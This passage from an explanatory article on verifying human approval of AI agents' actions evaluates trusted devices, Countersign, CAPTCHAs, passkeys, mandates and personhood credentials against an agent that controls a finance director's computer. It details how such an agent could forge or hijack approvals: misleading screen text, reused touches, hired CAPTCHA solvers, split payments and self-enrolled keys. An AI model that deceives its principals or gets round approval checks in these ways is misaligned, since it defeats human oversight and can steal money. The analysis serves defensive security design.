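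3. The agent requests the $50,000 transfer and gives the copy the approval request, with the decision "yes".
4. The bank receives exactly the messages it would have received if she had approved. By completeness, it has to accept.
5. The real finance director never received a request, so she approved nothing, and approval-binding fails.

The result would hold even if she could do cryptography in her head. It assumes that she and the bank share no secret beforehand, but a password wouldn't help, because she would have to type it on the platform and the agent could then reuse it. A printed list of single-use codes would also fail if she entered a code for a $500 invoice and the agent attached it to the $50,000 transfer.

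### What a trusted device has to do

The way out that Breckenridge and colleagues study is a trusted device, meaning hardware outside the agent's control that can show her an action and sign her decision. A bank branch where she approves payments in person would also fit their model. They prove that an I-HITL protocol exists if and only if the device meets two conditions:

- Between her and the device, either the device can show her something the agent can't read, or she can send it something the agent can't forge.
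- Between the device and the bank, either the bank can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the bank something the agent can't forge.

A device with a private screen is enough for the first condition. The device displays the payment with a fresh code, and she types the code into her ordinary computer if she agrees. The agent learns the code only after she has decided, and the code works only for that payment. She can instead approve on the device, using buttons the agent can't operate.

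Many devices can't show that the authorised person approved a particular action. A security key, the small USB device that people touch to log in, has a sensor that software can't press and a secret that nobody can copy out of it. But it has no screen, so the authorised person relies on the platform to describe what she is signing. If the platform shows her a $500 invoice but sends the key a $50,000 transfer, her touch signs the transfer.

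Other devices fail at enrolment because the bank can't tell where vk came from. The agent can then enrol its own key and approve everything from that point on. To prevent this, the device needs attestation, a certificate traceable to the manufacturer that shows genuine hardware generated the key.

Experiments don't yet show how much a separate device adds. Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine, but none of their tests compromised that machine's display. The case for a separate device therefore rests on keeping the decision out of the agent's reach and on having a signature that others can check.

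### Approvers who want to delegate

So far we have assumed that the finance director is honest. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol strong if it works even when she tries to hand her approvals to the agent, and weak if it works only when she doesn't try to.

Some banks issue card readers for online banking. The customer inserts a bank card, enters a PIN and the transaction details on the reader, and copies the resulting code into the computer. If she is honest, the code shows that she approved the transaction. But the reader holds no secret, so she could leave her card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the agent her PIN. The agent could then produce valid codes, and the bank couldn't tell who had entered the details.

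Under a strong protocol, a finance director who approves payments can't extract the signing key or change the device's settings so that it stops asking her. She can still approve a bad payment, but she can't then claim that an agent hijacked her approval. The bank has good reason to want such a protocol, since a director who faces 20 tests a day can save time and money by getting somebody else to do them.

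### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built a strong protocol called Countersign. It runs on Android phones, iPhones and Ledger hardware wallets, which are small devices made for approving cryptocurrency payments. The Android version works like this:

1. At enrolment, the phone generates a signing key in secure hardware. It sends the bank the public half with a certificate from Google, which shows that the key can't leave the hardware and that every use requires a biometric check such as a fingerprint.
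2. For each payment, the Countersign app displays the message and prevents other apps from covering it.
3. The finance director gives her fingerprint. The sensor sends its reading straight to the secure hardware, so software on the phone can't fake it.
4. The hardware signs the exact text on the screen, and the bank checks the signature. The bank also checks a fresh statement from Google that nobody has modified the app or the phone's operating system.

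The core logic took about 1,000 lines of code for the service and 150 for each app. Breckenridge and colleagues ran all three versions from start to finish on real devices. They did not test whether people read the messages, and they say a valid approval is not evidence that the person paid due attention.

The phone versions depend on an uncompromised operating system, because ordinary phone software draws the approval screen. On an iPhone, the bank has to assume the system is intact, because it gets no evidence of this. Android used to have a feature that drew the prompt in a protected part of the phone and signed what it displayed, but Google dropped it because few developers used it and it was costly to maintain. A Ledger wallet avoids the problem by controlling its own screen.

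Proof that the right person approved also depends on enrolment. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the bank has already linked the device to the finance director, for instance in a session before the agent took over her computer. She could later lend the device to a colleague. Only a biometric check at every approval would stop the colleague from approving in her place, so the Ledger version, which asks for a button press or a held touch, gives weaker evidence of who approved. On a phone, her fingerprint would have to be the only one registered.

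They also assume that agents can't physically press buttons, but somebody who wanted to delegate could connect a mechanical finger to the computer. Meunier's *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs* was published in 2021, when Cloudflare let visitors touch a security key instead of solving a CAPTCHA. He conceded that a drinking bird, a toy that repeatedly dips its beak, could press the sensor, but argued that it would get through more slowly than a solving service. That slowness gives some protection against spam but none against a single $50,000 payment. A fingerprint check would stop a simple presser, though.

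Breckenridge and colleagues also tested some approval gates in current use and found several of them inadequate.

### Does a CAPTCHA escape the proof?

The impossibility proof works only if the agent can run a copy of whatever the finance director does. A CAPTCHA is supposed to prevent this by requiring an ability that people have and the platform lacks. If she has to read a distorted word that no program can read, the copy fails at step 3. The theorem therefore doesn't directly rule out a CAPTCHA gate.

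If the agent can solve the test, the copy works again. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the harder puzzles 62% of the time, so at least one of three attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The bank would then hold a valid answer for a payment that the finance director never saw.

An agent that can't solve the test can hire a stranger to solve it. The copy then consists of a program and that person. The bank receives the same messages it would have received from the finance director, so the rest of the proof still holds. The attack now takes one human-work unit, which doesn't count as a barrier under the theorem.

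If the agent instead sends the finance director the puzzle with a false caption, she still has not approved the $50,000 payment, because no one has asked her to.

A CAPTCHA that contains the payment details and a one-time code, as some banks used around 2010, comes closer to showing that the authorised person approved. Like the device's private screen, it is meant to show her a code that the platform can't read. If no program could read or redraw the picture, and the agent had nobody else to ask, she would have to see the payment before the bank could get the code. But the distortion hides the code only from programs, so any stranger could read it for the agent, and the bank can't check that the agent has no human helpers.

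### Passkeys

Several other methods replace the CAPTCHA with hardware or a signature. The most widespread is the passkey, a pair of cryptographic keys made for one website, with the private key stored on the user's device. Ganesan (2026) notes in *Agent Authenticator* that the browser, rather than the user, supplies the website's address, so a fake site can't use the key. Each signature requires a human gesture and records separately whether somebody was present and whether the device verified the user.

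A touch alone is evidence that somebody acted, and a fingerprint is evidence that the finance director was there. Neither shows that she approved this payment if the agent controls the screen on which she reads the request. The bank can have the passkey sign a value calculated from the payment, which ties the signature to the right amount and payee, but the screen may have shown her something else. An attacker then needs one touch or fingerprint that she meant for another purpose, and gets it for free.

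### Signed mandates

A finance director who doesn't want to approve every payment can sign a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do. Ganesan's version lists the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The director signs it with an ordinary passkey. A separate program, which the agent can't control, holds the agent's keys and signs only what the mandate allows.

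The authorised person might let the agent pay existing suppliers up to $5,000 at a time until the end of the year, and require it to ask about any new payee. A routine $3,000 payment goes through with a marker that the agent acted within its mandate. A $50,000 transfer to a new account triggers a request to her own device, and her signature covers only that transfer.

The mandate therefore supports the third claim only for payments it refers back to her for approval. For the rest, it shows that she approved limits in advance. An attacker who stays within those limits needs no human help. If the mandate capped only the size of each payment, the attacker could take $50,000 in ten payments to an existing supplier's account. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes also checking each transaction against a total limit.

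Ganesan has not built the system. His analysis leaves out attackers with administrator rights on the user's machine, whereas Breckenridge and colleagues give the agent full control of it. A user who reads the draft mandate on a screen that the agent controls might sign broader limits than she intended, and those limits would apply to every later payment.

Companies are already working on mandates for payments. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) expresses the user's authorisation as signed mandates and uses a hash to tie them to the transaction's contents. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that publishes passkey standards, set up a working group on authentication for agents and began developing payment specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). According to the Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic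 Interactions*, there is still "no consistent way to verify user intent".

### Approval requests sent to a phone

Many companies already send approval requests to a phone. Auth0 recommends a method that follows a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which lets the agent do other work while it waits for the user's answer. In Auth0's sample code, the developer's agent program writes the question that the user reads, so the bank would need to write that text itself.

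Breckenridge and colleagues found that push-approval apps have most of what a trusted device needs, but classed them as providing neither strong nor weak I-HITL. They took Duo's app as their example and assumed its safest settings. The phone signs an approval, but the bank gets no evidence of where the key came from and must rely on Duo's report that the user approved. If the bank trusts Duo to check the phone, display the right text and report honestly, the bank could have strong protection on Android, but it still couldn't prove the approval to a court or an auditor.

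Settings also matter, because a gate is only as strong as the easiest method it accepts. Many of these apps accept a tap on the touchscreen, which software on the phone can imitate, and fall back on text messages if the app isn't available. Such fallbacks make sense for a user who has lost her phone and wants to log in, but they can weaken a gate.

### Credentials for distinct people

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who holds no other credential of the same kind, ideally without revealing their identity. World, the best-known system, issues one after scanning a person's irises. Quartz reports that a verified person can use World's AgentKit to register one or more agents, each of which can then prove to websites that a unique human is behind it.

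This is useful for a shop that wants to limit each customer to two tickets. It does not show the bank that anyone looked at the payment, and a credential that hides the holder's name can't show that the holder is the finance director. World also has a package for approving agents' actions. Breckenridge and colleagues found that the agent writes the description in the app and that the proof doesn't cover this description. Under a draft specification, the phone would also sign a statement of whether a biometric check took place. Breckenridge and colleagues say this would give strong protection for actions registered with World.

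Idena, a cryptocurrency network, used a human test to try to give each person one account. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes, so that hardly anyone could keep more than one account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) report in *Compressed to 0* that bots failed to create fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022.

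People passed Idena's tests, but many of them didn't control their accounts. Operators recruited participants, kept the secret keys and collected the rewards. Each account earned $2 to $14 per round for about half an hour's work. By May 2022, 23 groups controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred most of this from patterns of transactions, but operators with about 14% of the accounts confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. One of those colleagues, Nikulin, is a founder of Idena, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

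*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests measuring these services by what an attacker pays for each additional credential. In 2023 Gizmodo relayed a report that people in China were buying iris data from Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. The company behind World ID replied that sellers were passing on verified World IDs rather than iris scans, but a buyer needs only the ID to pose as a distinct person. More recently, EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* repeated the complaint that verified accounts are for sale.

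If a credential costs $30, a spammer who earns $0.001 per message has to send 30,000 messages to recover that cost. A website could prevent this by limiting each credential to 1,000 messages. For the thief at the bank, $30 is only 0.06% of the payment, even though it is 15,000 times the price of a bought CAPTCHA answer.

### Comparing the methods

The table assumes that the bank has enrolled the finance director correctly and that the agent controls her computer but not her phone or other devices.

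| Method | Did a human act? | Was it the finance director? | Did she approve this exact payment? | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Only if no program passes | Not shown | Not shown | A capable program, or about 0.2 cents |
| Security key with a touch | Yes, unless a machine pressed it | Only if nobody else has the key | Not shown | A touch meant for something else |
| Passkey with a fingerprint | Yes | Yes | Not if the agent controls the screen | A fingerprint meant for something else |
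| Mandate, routine payment | When she signed the mandate | When she signed the mandate | No, only the limits | A payment within the limits |
| Mandate, fresh approval | Yes | Yes | Yes, if her device shows the true payment | Her mistaken consent |
| Push-approval app | Yes, if the provider is reliable | Yes, with a biometric check | Yes, if the provider is reliable | Her mistaken consent, or a weaker fallback |
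| Countersign on a phone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Her mistaken consent, or control of her phone |
| Personhood credential | When the holder enrolled | Not shown | Not shown | A willing holder, or a bought credential |

The authorised person's mistaken consent may cost an attacker very little, as the experiments on approval screens showed. But with a trusted device, the attacker has to get her consent to the real payment and can't buy it from a stranger. Breckenridge and colleagues don't estimate the cost of taking over a phone instead. That would probably cost far more than a CAPTCHA answer, but a thief might spend thousands of dollars to steal $50,000.

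### Costs, privacy and exclusion

A trusted device saves the approver time. Meunier reports that touching a security key took five seconds, compared with 32 seconds for a CAPTCHA. With the best screen tested by Hossain and colleagues, people spent 33 seconds reading each request. If the finance director reads at the same speed, reading and approving 20 requests a day with a security key would take less than 13 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for two-minute puzzles.

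The bank has to change its own systems, and the company may have to buy hardware. Countersign runs on phones that people already own, but it has no backup for the signing key because a person could give a backup to an agent. Anyone who loses the phone has to enrol again, so a company with one approver would need a second person or device to keep its payments from stopping. Enrolling again has to be as strict as enrolling the first time, since a thief who can register a new phone doesn't need the old one.

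Attestation reveals little new to a bank, which already knows who its approvers are, but an ordinary website could use the same certificate to help track people. Security keys reduce this risk by sharing one identifier across a batch. Each batch is supposed to contain at least 100,000 keys, but Meunier found that some manufacturers' batches were smaller. Ganesan warns that services could link the hardware certificates in his design, and suggests anonymous credentials as future work.

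Iris scans raise greater concerns because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Biometric Update reports that in October 2025 the Philippine privacy regulator ordered World's developer to stop processing data in the country, and that World said it would appeal.

Every method also excludes some people. People who can't see well may not be able to solve a picture CAPTCHA, and people whose fingerprints don't scan can't pass a fingerprint check. World offers verification with identity documents as well as iris scans, but as of October 2026 only to people from 17 countries. A company can give its finance director whichever device suits her, but a website can't do that for millions of anonymous visitors.

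*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) lists coercion among the risks of digital identity, and a trusted device gives little protection against it. If somebody threatens the finance director until she presses her finger to the phone, the bank receives the same signature as it would if she had approved willingly.

### What a human test can still add

A CAPTCHA in front of the trusted device would add little. The bank could require one before it sends a request to the finance director's phone, so an agent couldn't flood her with requests for free. But 100 requests would then cost an attacker 20 cents, or nothing if the agent could solve the test. A limit of a few unapproved requests a day would work better.

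Some human effort could be worth adding on the device itself, because it would address a question that Breckenridge and colleagues leave open, whether the finance director paid attention. She could retype the payee's account number and the amount there, as retyping helped people notice suspicious requests in experiments by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues. Some Ledger models accept typed text, and customers already enter transaction details on bank card readers. In the model, a keypad that the agent can't operate meets the first condition for a trusted device even if its screen isn't trustworthy, because she tells the device what she is approving.

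This is a human test in a loose sense, because any program could copy an account number. The protection comes from the keypad, and the effort of typing only helps her notice a mistake. The protection also fails if she copies the number from an invoice that the agent has altered, because she will then type in the thief's account number even if the device works correctly. For a new supplier, she needs to take the number from somewhere the agent can't edit, such as a paper contract or a call to a phone number she already had.
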